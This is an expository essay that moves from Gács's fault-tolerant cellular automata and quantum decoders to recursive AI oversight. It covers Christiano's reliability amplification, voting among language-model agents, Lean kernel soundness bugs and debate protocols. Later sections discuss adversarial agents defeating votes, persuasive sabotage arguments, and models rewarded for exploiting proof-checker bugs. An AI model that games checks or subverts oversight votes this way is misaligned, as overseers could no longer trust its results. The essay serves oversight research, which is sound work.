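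Cells of a fixed size can contain a hierarchy of any height because the information for higher levels is spread across many cells. Gács gives an example in which each cell has 12 bits and each colony has 31 cells. Five of a cell's bits give its address in the colony, from 0 to 30, and another bit stores data. The data bits of the first 12 cells, in order, form the 12-bit state of one second-level cell. That state also begins with a five-bit address, which gives the colony's place in a supercolony of $31\times31=961$ cells. These five bits are in five different cells, so each cell stores its full address in its own colony but at most one bit of the colony's address in the supercolony.

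This example does not tolerate errors. To survive a fault, a colony keeps three copies of the state of the cell it simulates. Each cell in the colony also has an age, which counts the steps of a work period of length $U$ and determines what the cell does next. During one work period, the colony does the following.

1. It takes a majority vote among its three copies.
2. It fetches the states of the two neighbouring colonies.
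3. It computes the next state of the simulated cell and stores the result in the first third of a holding area.
4. It repeats all of this from the beginning for the second third, and again for the last third.
5. It replaces the old copies with the new ones.

A single fault corrupts at most one of the three new copies, and the vote in the next work period corrects the error. If a fault changes a cell's address or age, the cell can restore the right value from its neighbours.

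The simulated cell therefore fails only if at least two faults strike the colony in the same work period. If each cell fails with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, this happens with probability of order $(QU\varepsilon)^2$. So each level reduces a damage probability of $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon^2$, apart from a constant factor. Concatenated quantum codes rely on the same squaring, and Tsirelson's and Gács's designs inspired Aharonov and Ben-Or's threshold proof for quantum computing.

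When faults ruin a whole colony, the next level treats it as one wrong cell and repairs it using the neighbouring colonies. Corrections then pass down the hierarchy, as each colony uses its collective state to correct its members. A cell at the bottom can have the wrong bit only if some level has failed to pass the right one down or the highest level involved has gone wrong. The probabilities of these failures shrink so fast from level to level that they add up to less than one third. Every cell therefore keeps the right bit with a probability above two thirds, however long the line runs.

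### Damage to the organisation itself

The harder problem is that faults can damage the hierarchy itself, because it exists only in the states of the cells. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) applies the same method to a computer with one head moving along a tape. In that design, only the lowest machine is hardware, and all the machines above it are simulated. If faults scramble the addresses in some stretch of a line, that stretch no longer contains a colony that can vote or a cell of the next automaton.

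Gács separates ordinary data errors, which voting and error-correcting codes can handle, from damage of other kinds.

A cell whose address or age conflicts with its neighbours' wipes itself and becomes vacant. Neighbours then rebuild the missing cells to fit. If they can't close a gap quickly, it grows until the rest of the colony is gone, which clears away leftover cells that would otherwise block a new colony. Gács proves that after a while every remaining cell can be traced back to a full colony, apart from the special cells that start new colonies.

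Suppose faults erase two neighbouring colonies and write one false colony into the middle of the gap. Every cell inside it is consistent with its neighbours, but the colony is half a colony's length out of place. Cells at its edges cannot detect which side is wrong. Gács compares such structures to viruses and cancer. The false colony's own cells must take part in removing it, so the rules have to apply to them as well. Gács therefore extended the definition of the simulated automaton to allow cells in irregular positions with gaps between them. The false colony then counts as a legitimate cell in the wrong place, which the next level's rules can handle.

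Gács built the simulation program into the cells' rule, so colonies don't store a description of the automaton they simulate. Having each colony store one and look up what to do would be a natural design, but if faults changed the description, the colony would go on to simulate the wrong machine, perhaps very reliably.

This last step requires a rule that contains instructions for simulating an automaton with the same kind of rule. Such a rule exists for much the same reason that a computer program can print its own text (Kleene's recursion theorem). The machine can still run any program a user wants, because the user's program is ordinary data and only the program that maintains the hierarchy is built into the rule.

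### Working without a clock or an organised start

In the 1986 version, all cells update together. The 2001 version removes the common clock and lets each cell update at its own random times. Neighbouring colonies may then be at different stages of their work, so they need more elaborate rules for exchanging messages. Repairs also have to give each rebuilt cell an age consistent with the ages of the cells around it.

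Gács removes the clock only under a narrower noise model. With a clock, the proof works even if an adversary chooses what the faulty cells do, under much the same limit on coinciding faults as in Toom's stability theorem. Without a clock, noise may change the rates at which cells switch states, but only by small amounts that stay fixed. The update times are also random, which is much easier to handle than times chosen by an adversary.

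Most versions of the machine have to start with every level of the hierarchy already in place. The exception is a line of cells that stores only a small amount of information, where all the cells can start in the same state. The cells form colonies spontaneously, and those colonies form larger ones. The cells need a source of nearly fair coin tosses to do this.

If the input is long, someone has to write it into the line in encoded form. The user picks a level reliable enough that a fault there is unlikely during the whole computation, and the machine computes at that level. Since the damage probability is squared with each level, the required number of levels grows only like $\log\log t$ for a computation of $t$ steps. The number of cells can stay within a constant factor of the original, but the slowdown is slightly worse than any fixed power of $\log t$. To get the answer, the user reads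 the right cells after the right number of steps, and each symbol is wrong with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$.

As far as Gács could tell in 2001, a one-dimensional memory for even a single bit requires all the organisation of a general fault-tolerant computer.

### Who has checked it, and who has run it

The 2001 paper fills more than 200 journal pages. The logician Robert Solovay read parts of it before publication and found important errors, which Gács corrected. Lawrence Gray, who had proved some of the strongest results in favour of the conjecture, refereed the paper and discussed it with Gács in detail. Gray wrote a 44-page reader's guide, which the journal published alongside the paper. Later work treats the result as established. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), for example, states it as a theorem.

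Toom never liked the complexity of Gács's construction. He tried cells whose states are real numbers on a circle, and stored the information in the number of times the states wind around that circle over one trip around a closed loop of cells. The memory lasts an extremely long time if the circle of states is large, but adding cells does not make it last longer and may make it fail sooner. In 2023 Gács wrote that finding a simpler one-dimensional example was still an open challenge.

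Balasubramanian and colleagues quote a rough estimate of between $2^{24}$ and $2^{400}$ states per cell. Each cell would therefore need 24 to 400 bits, which is not much memory for a modern device. The difficulty is the number of rules and the size of the colonies.

In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) ran part of the simplified version from Gray's guide. Each cell has 293 bits and reads five neighbours on each side, and 271 cells form a colony. The simulation left out the automaton's self-simulation and tested only whether the cells could keep their addresses and ages in order. Noise replaced the entire contents of cells for 500 steps. Once the noise stopped, the line of cells recovered from replacement rates of up to about 50%, but not from 60%.

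These figures are weak evidence about the threshold of the full machine. A work period in this version lasts $128\times271=34,688$ steps, so the noise lasted for less than 2% of one period, and no colony was simulating anything. A full colony would perform about 9.4 million cell updates per work period. If any two faults among them could ruin it, each level would be more reliable than the last only for $\varepsilon$ below about $10^{-14}$. The true threshold is probably higher, because most pairs of faults do no harm, but I don't expect it to be anywhere near 50%.

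At 60% noise, the line sometimes settled into a perfectly regular pattern of colonies with every address shifted. This is the false structure Gács worried about, extended across the whole line, and no cell could detect it by checking its neighbours.

The attempt also revealed mistakes in Gray's guide. One rule required a cell's position to compute its address, and two others each required the other's result first. Masumori and colleagues fixed these mistakes. They found no easy fix for a third, in which a cell needs information from another cell that is too far away for it to read. This problem affects the self-simulation part of Gray's version, but not Gács's original.

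### Quantum versions

Quantum error correction in two dimensions has the same difficulty as memory on a line. The toric code stores quantum information in qubits on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined. Its checks locate only the two end points of each chain of errors, not the faulty qubits themselves, just as errors on a line show up only at the ends of a run. Most designs send the check results to a central computer that works out how to pair up the points.

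Balasubramanian and colleagues removed that computer by adapting Tsirelson's automaton. They first rewrote its voting and swapping to use only comparisons between neighbouring bits, then extended the procedure to the grid. Each small group of qubits measures its checks, applies a correction that depends only on nearby results, and discards the results a few steps later. The basic repair takes 48 steps on a three-by-three patch and is repeated at larger scales. A wrong measurement counts as one more fault. When the fault rate is below the threshold, the stored information lasts for a time that grows exponentially with a power of the grid's width.

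The schedule is still hardwired, as in Tsirelson's line. Each site needs a reliable read-only memory of about $\log L$ bits for a grid of width $L$, and all sites follow a common clock. The design also needs either measurements or ancilla resets to remove entropy.

The same authors show how to use a third dimension to remove the part of the schedule that changes over time. They stack many toric codes in layers and assign one step of the schedule to every other layer. The encoded states move through the stack and undergo the operations in the right order, while each location keeps repeating its own operation. The scheme still needs a clock and a rule that differs from place to place.

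Their simulations suggest a threshold of at most about $10^{-4}$. The proof guarantees an improvement only after as many as 34 levels, which would take a grid about $3^{34}$, or $1.7\times10^{16}$, sites wide. This bound is very loose, and early simulations suggest that two or three levels are enough.

*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) also removes the wired-in schedule. All sites follow one fixed rule, and each stores its position and the current step in the schedule. The sites correct errors in these records using Toom's rule, adjusted because neighbours' positions should differ by one. As in Gács's construction, blocks of sites simulate larger sites that follow the same rule. The resulting quantum computer needs no controller, and a user chooses its program by preparing the initial state.

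That state has to be encoded at every level before the machine starts. The sites also need continual contact with an environment that removes entropy. Dünnweber and colleagues prove their theorem for sites that update simultaneously and only outline an argument for doing without a clock. They did not calculate the threshold. Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake expect it to be too small to be practical (*Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes*, 2026).

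Selub and colleagues instead kept some reliable parts. Their two-dimensional quantum computer has a small, error-free classical processor at each site. These processors push the end points of each group of error chains toward one corner of the group, where they meet and cancel. In simulations of a memory of this kind, the threshold is about 1.1%. The comparable threshold for the toric code automaton, which also tolerates faults in its classical parts, is at most about 0.01%. The designs differ in other ways, so the reliable processors may not account for all of the difference, but a hundredfold improvement would be a good reason to keep them, given how rarely ordinary electronics fail.

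### What Gács still trusts

Compared with the earlier schemes, the list of trusted parts in Gács's line is short.

- **The rule.** Faults change the states of cells and never the rule they follow. That rule includes the program for maintaining the hierarchy, and also fixes which cells are neighbours.
- **The noise.** Faults are rare, and many of them seldom strike together.
- **Parallel work.** Every cell keeps updating. The reliable Turing machine avoids this requirement only because its faults occur where the head is working, and the rest of the tape keeps its contents.
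- **Cooling.** The heat from erasing errors has to escape, which is easier from a line than from a solid block.

A user with a long input also has to encode it correctly and know where and when to read the answer. The table compares these requirements with those of the other schemes, using the simplest version of the quantum threshold theorem.

| Does the scheme need... | Von Neumann's circuit | Quantum threshold theorem | Toom's rule | Tsirelson's line | Gács's line (2001) |
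|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that faults never change? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rare faults that seldom coincide? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many operations at once? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somewhere for entropy to go? | Yes | Yes, by way of fresh ancillas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An error-free controller? | No | Yes, but a longer proof removes it | No | No | No |
| A plan that differs from part to part? | Yes, the wiring | Yes, the circuit | No | Yes, the schedule | No |
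| A common clock? | Yes | Yes | To compute, but not to store a bit | Yes | No |
| A correct start, apart from scattered errors? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for long inputs |

Gács relies most on the assumption that faults cannot change a cell's rule. If a fault could change it, as training changes an AI system's rule, the cell would keep making the same mistake, and the squaring argument would no longer apply to that cell. If the cells form a line, a single cell that permanently stopped passing messages would cut the machine in two.

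Dünnweber and colleagues store part of their rule in the cells' states, where the machine can repair it. This part is the program that specifies what a block simulates, and blocks restore it by comparing copies with their neighbours to the north and east. But the cells still need a rule for comparing the copies and carrying out the program, and that rule has to be right in every cell.

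## How can recursive AI oversight keep errors from growing?

Gács's line of cells stays reliable because each level of the hierarchy fails far less often than the level below it. By contrast, a team of AI systems tends to fail more often than its individual members. Splitting a hard question among many assistants makes the team more capable, but one bad assistant may be enough to spoil the answer.

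Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016, two years before the papers on debate and amplification, and looked to fault-tolerant computing for a remedy.

### How failures multiply

Suppose ten helpers each fail 1% of the time, independently, and the joint answer is bad if any of them fails. The chance of a bad answer is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. In amplification, the next assistant imitates the whole team, including its failures, and ten copies of that assistant form the next team. That team fails 63% of the time, and the one after it fails more than 99.99% of the time. If the first helpers each fail only one time in a million, the team's failure rate still reaches 63% after six rounds.

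In Christiano's model, each run of the system produces a benign policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an adversarial one with probability $\varepsilon$. A policy is a rule for responding to inputs, and it is benign only if it behaves acceptably on every input. Reliability amplification combines several such runs into a system of similar ability whose probability of being adversarial is much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

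### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's procedure draws three agents at random. They discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, two or three of the agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, and the vote can't help in those cases. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good agents could not tell the bad proposal from their own, the group would choose it in a third of those cases, and the failure rate would be back at 1%. If they always recognise it, the failure rate falls from $\varepsilon$ to about $3\varepsilon^2$, or 0.03%. Christiano treated this $O(\varepsilon^2)$ rate as the best case.

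Suppose each of the ten helpers is itself a voting group of three. The team's failure rate is then about $10\times3\varepsilon^2=30\varepsilon^2$. This is the threshold calculation for quantum codes with $c=30$, though Christiano did not put it in these terms. The threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round of voting and team-building, then to 0.027%, then to about two in a million. A failure rate of 5% rises to 7.5% and then to 17%.

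Good agents may be only somewhat better than chance at spotting a bad proposal. If the group still chooses the bad proposal one time in ten, voting lowers the failure rate only to about $0.3\varepsilon$, which isn't enough to offset a tenfold increase. A second round of voting, with nine agents instead of three, would lower the rate to $0.09\varepsilon$, which is just enough to offset it.

Voting also costs ability, because agents spend time criticising proposals that they could have spent working on the question. Say that a round of voting divides the failure rate by $R$ and lowers capability by $\Delta$, while a round of team-building multiplies the failure rate by $R'$ and raises capability by $\Delta'$. Making up for one round of team-building takes $\log R'/\log R$ rounds of voting. Capability therefore grows, with no loss of reliability, only if

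$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

In the last example, $R'$ is 10 and $R$ is about 3.3, so a round of team-building must add at least 1.9 times as much capability as a round of voting removes. The condition is much easier to meet in the best case, where voting reduces $\varepsilon$ to $O(\varepsilon^2)$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, one round of voting then makes up for any fixed number of rounds of team-building. Christiano thought the general condition was quite plausible but far from certain.

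There is also a floor. Christiano noted that the reliability of the human, and of the training procedure, limits how far the failure rate can fall. Von Neumann's last gate sets a similar limit, although a gate's error rate is a fixed number and a person's depends on the question. (How many wrong human judgments a protocol can absorb is a separate matter.)

### What the vote needs

Redundant computing normally relies on all the working copies giving the same right answer. Suppose instead a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. Three agents will nearly always give three different answers, so counting identical answers is useless. If the agents with good answers cannot settle on one of them, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and the failure rate then stays at 1% however many agents take part.

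The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If two well-meaning people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, then even if they never adopt its proposal, it can use its vote to decide between their own two, favoring one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. At least one of the three agents is bad about $3\varepsilon$ of the time, so a bad agent with this much influence could make the group less reliable than a single agent.

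On a long task, the agents also need a shared working state from which any of them could continue. Each agent may have its own plan, and choosing one agent's action commits the group to that agent's plan. Without a shared state, the others can't carry on if that agent later fails.

Discussion is meant to help the good agents recognise one another and build this shared state, but it can also spread mistakes, which would violate the $\varepsilon^2$ calculation's assumption that agents fail independently. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tests groups of language models that discuss a question before answering. In 65 of 100 failures examined by hand, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer had come up in the discussion but was not selected as the final answer. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often discussion helps.

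### When every copy fails on the same question

An early objection to Christiano's scheme was that on some questions every agent might be likely to fail, and voting then makes a wrong answer more likely. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time.

Christiano replied that this is a different problem, which he called security amplification. Reliability amplification deals with rare failures, like a person who feels an irresistible urge to do harm one day in a million. Colleagues can outvote that person. But a clever argument for sabotage might persuade anyone who reads it. If it persuades one person, it would also persuade ten copies of that person, so a vote among them wouldn't help.

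The proposed defence is to break each question into pieces so simple that no copy sees anything as complex as the argument. This works only if splitting always makes questions simpler and the simplest questions contain no such attacks. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. The defence also limits what the group can do. For example, it would have to translate a sentence without any translator seeing all of it.

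Even a small chance that workers fail together limits how reliable majority voting can be. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model in which nine workers usually err independently but sometimes enter a shared state with a different error rate. If each worker is normally wrong 1% of the time, then without the shared state a majority of the nine is wrong about once in 80 million questions. But if one question in a thousand puts them all in a state where each is wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in a thousand questions, and adding workers doesn't help.

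### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With 20 disks this takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In experiments from 2025, language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

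In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with a system called MAKER. Each call to a language model handles a single move. The model receives the solution method, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program keeps asking for answers to each step until one is three votes ahead of every other, then gives the winning position to the next call. The program discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because a confused model tends to ramble. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even in 2025, and made every move correctly.

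The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the method allows only one right move at each step, the voters are runs of the same model, and the shared state is just a list of disks that every voter writes out in full.

The effect of requiring a lead of $k$ votes has a short derivation. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $m$ wrong votes, it contains $m+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{m+k}(1-p)^m$. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, with probability $p^m(1-p)^{m+k}$. The second probability is the first multiplied by $((1-p)/p)^k$, whatever $m$ is. So

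$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong answer wins})}{\Pr(\text{right answer wins})}=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k,$$

and when this ratio is small, it is almost equal to the error per step. For $p=0.99$ it is $(1/99)^k$.

| Required lead $k$ | Error per step | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | $10^{-2}$ | about $10^{-4365}$ |
| 2 | $1.02\times10^{-4}$ | about $10^{-44}$ |
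| 3 | $1.03\times10^{-6}$ | 36% |
| 4 | $1.04\times10^{-8}$ | 99% |

Raising the required lead $k$ from 3 to 4 takes about a third more votes. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as does the thickness of von Neumann's bundles. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand answers of normal length. At that rate, a lead of three leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole run.

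That figure assumes independent errors. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But with around ten errors expected in each run, this test could have detected only a strong tendency to repeat mistakes. In the full run, when they accepted badly formatted and overlong answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence would predict. Discarding those answers removed much of the excess.

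One step took 18 votes. Two wrong answers competed with the right one, and in both the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and made the same bad move. But they gave different resulting positions, and MAKER counts the move and the position together, so the votes for the bad move were split between them. Meyerson and colleagues call correlated errors an open problem, and warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

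In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. Checkers Jumping asks the player to swap two blocks of pieces along a row, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces in each block. OpenAI's o4-mini model, working one move at a time, failed beyond 11 pieces. It hardly ever erred on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. If $p$ is 0.4, the formula gives the wrong answer a 77% chance of winning with a required lead of three and a 98% chance with a required lead of ten. The objection to Christiano's scheme therefore applies here even without a clever argument or an attacker.

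Pushkin and Abbé reached 13 pieces by giving the model more context. When the votes on a step differ, their system collects forecasts several moves ahead, starting from the current and previous positions, and combines their predictions for that step. Which steps were hard also varied between models, which suggests that mixing models would help.

### The program that counts the votes

MAKER can tolerate unreliable voters because other parts of the system are reliable. People supplied the solution method and decided what counted as one step. An ordinary program carried the position from each call to the next and counted the votes, and nothing checked that program.

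The plan may not have to come from people. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to split up a multiplication and vote on the proposals, though the program still counted the votes. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test.

This program, the exact part of the system, can be as simple as the tamper-proof counter in a bank's replicas. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) describes a controller that only copies blocks of text, keeps track of addresses and chooses among a fixed set of branches, while a language model does everything else. Together they can simulate any Turing machine, using a constant number of model calls per step.

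*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a language model in the program's job. The task was to compute MD5, a standard scrambling function, in 196 dependent steps. One model, the driver, had to call the right operation at each step and carry four 32-bit numbers forward, while exact tools did the arithmetic. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 runs on that service never produced an answer, though some of these were abandoned development runs. If all the steps are equally hard, the runs that produced an answer had about one error per 400 steps, which is far too many for a task of a million steps.

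Pai and Xian then replaced the exact tools with a second model and took the majority of three answers for each operation. Voting fixed nearly all the arithmetic errors. Most of the remaining failures came from the driver, which passed on a wrong number or skipped steps, and those runs still failed when every arithmetic mistake was corrected. A designer could also put the driver's work to a vote, as MAKER in effect does with its positions, but some component would still have to count those votes.

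A program that runs exactly as written can still do the wrong thing. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the model in charge, and the managing program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed most of these 26 failures on another agent.

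Wang and colleagues also used an AI annotator to read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In the others, the fault was often in a plan that the agents would have followed again. According to the annotator, an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of these errors, but nobody reran the tasks with such a judge.

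Theoretical results support using a judge that never accepts a wrong step. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) adapts methods from coding theory to networks of agents and finds that MAKER has the structure it recommends based on its theorems. But the theorems cover missing answers, not persuasive wrong ones, and they assume that local checks are sound. In mathematics, software can come close to providing sound checks.

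### Proof checkers

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, but a sound checker can pick out a right answer even when it is very rare. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, a user can run it about a hundred times and keep the attempt that passes. The checker has to be more accurate when the model succeeds less often. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million, about one in 10,000 of the proofs it accepts from this model will be bad.

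*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the system behind most of the AI proofs of 2026, a small program called the kernel does this checking. The other software that helps write a proof, including any AI model, does not need to be reliable. If the kernel and the machine running it work correctly, any theorem the kernel accepts follows from Lean's axioms.

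This let people rely on proofs that nobody could read in full. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the community rushed to check the proof with a kernel that Breitner had just created.

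Kernels are software and can have bugs, which AI models became good at finding in 2026. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for July 22, Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug that could make the kernel accept any statement, but it was useful only to an attacker who already had more direct methods. Days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of another bug, and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted it too.

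*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains how the false proof passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect that part, but the false proof put something there that an older version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report.

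Two independent checkers protect very well against accidental errors, because independent faults seldom coincide. They protect less well against a search for an input that defeats both, because a bug in a checker causes the same failure every time it gets the same input. Christiano's distinction between reliability and security therefore also applies to mechanical checkers, which have no judgment to corrupt. Breitner had not seen an AI model exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but training a model to get proofs accepted would reward it for doing so.

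In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he thought that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. But soon afterwards, an OpenAI researcher used a specialised AI to help Lean's developers search for further bugs, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the ones they found in the official kernel. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's remark may still hold for errors in ordinary use.

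Lean's developers responded by proving a kernel correct. Claude, working under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent, meaning that everything it accepts holds in a standard model built from set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users must still trust. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Relying on that kernel is slightly circular, but a bug in it would matter only if the consistency proof happened to exploit it. The compiler and supporting software that run con-leche could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm, so that users can run both versions and compare the results.

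The worry about supporting software is realistic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw in a basic function for cutting up text, not in the kernel's logic.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Even with a perfect kernel, someone must still decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\ge3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. People would discover this mistake, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will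 accept its proof.

OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who knows only that "the Lean code checks" could easily assume it does.

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument it came from is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean version still proves the theorem if its formal statement is right. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, and a mathematician who knows Lean can usually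 judge a short statement easily.

Some statements are long. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

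## How many wrong human judgments can oversight tolerate?

Even with a proof checker, people have to judge whether a formal statement matches what they meant. Most of an AI system's work has no formal statement, so people have to judge much more. The number of wrong judgments that oversight can tolerate depends on how the protocol uses those judgments.

### When human answers define what is correct

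Formal models of debate start from a computation that would give the right verdict but is too large for anyone to run in full. For a long legal contract, the computation might consist of asking a lawyer, who serves as the oracle, about every passage and combining the answers. Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), call the computation $M$ and the human oracle $H$, and picture $M(H)$ as a tree with human answers at its leaves. With debate, people don't have to run the whole tree.

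People don't always give the same answer twice, so $H$ returns a probability for each answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol that allows for this. Alice goes through the computation one bit at a time and states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the bit is a human answer, that is the probability that a person would say yes. Bob can object at any step. The verifier then checks only that step, by asking the oracle the question many times and comparing the results with Alice's probability.

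The number of times a question must be repeated depends on how sensitive the final verdict is to the human answers. If changing the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the verdict by at most one point, the protocol's formula requires 20 to 30 million answers to a single question. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary. Even so, no person could serve as this oracle, although a model trained to predict human answers might.

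The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the verdict matches what $M(H)$ would have produced. It doesn't compare the human answers with anything else. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that proofs of this kind treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Repeating a question averages out random slips, but if people usually get the question wrong, the protocol reproduces their mistake.

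A faulty gate in von Neumann's circuits departs from its rule, but an oracle whose answers define correctness has no rule to depart from, so by construction the base of the tree cannot fail. The debate papers don't make this comparison. The risk lies in a separate claim, that $M(H)$ is safe even though people make mistakes. UK AISI calls this a lot to ask of $M$, which would have to repeat questions often enough to average out noise, and find different questions wherever people are consistently wrong.

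### Mistakes in unknown places

Hilton and Irving propose assuming instead that people make few mistakes, without assuming that anyone knows where. If $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(H(x)\text{ is wrong}\bigr)\le\varepsilon.$$

They then change the rules of debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark a set of questions, as long as a question drawn from $\mu$ has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being in the set. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any other. (In practice, a saved copy of Bob would decide which questions count as marked.)

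The set of questions that people actually get wrong is one of the sets Bob could have marked. If Alice's argument holds for every set he could mark, it also holds when the true answers replace the mistaken ones, so its conclusion is correct. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

This makes some true claims impossible to defend. If $\mu$ covers a million questions equally and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob can mark 10,000 questions, which may be every question that bears on the topic. In an extreme example from one reader of the proposal, the oracle determines whether any given program eventually halts, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs have behaviour relevant to that one, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle. An argument needs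 support from many different kinds of question to win under these rules.

A more serious problem is the choice of $\mu$. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally meet or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to them, and UK AISI warns that these can be very different. For example, people might err on 1% of everyday questions, nearly always ones about combining several probabilities. If debaters learn to turn every dispute into such a question, people could be wrong almost every time they are asked, while their error rate on everyday questions stays at 1%.

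Toom's grid does not have this weakness. His theorem allows a fault to change a cell in any way, but it requires that, for any chosen set of places, faults rarely occur at all of them. Debaters choose which human answers the verdict depends on, so they can violate the corresponding condition without making any human less reliable.

Developers can find the second distribution by recording the questions the trained debaters ask. They would then have to estimate the human error rate on those questions, and further training could change the questions again.

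The same reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$, since many of the questions have no known right answers. The reply suggested two methods. The first is to put more effort into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and see how often their answers match the ordinary ones. If the experts re-examined 300 questions drawn from $\mu$ and found no mistakes, that would be fair evidence for an error rate below 1%, because a sample of that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time if the rate were 1%. This method misses any mistake that the experts also make.

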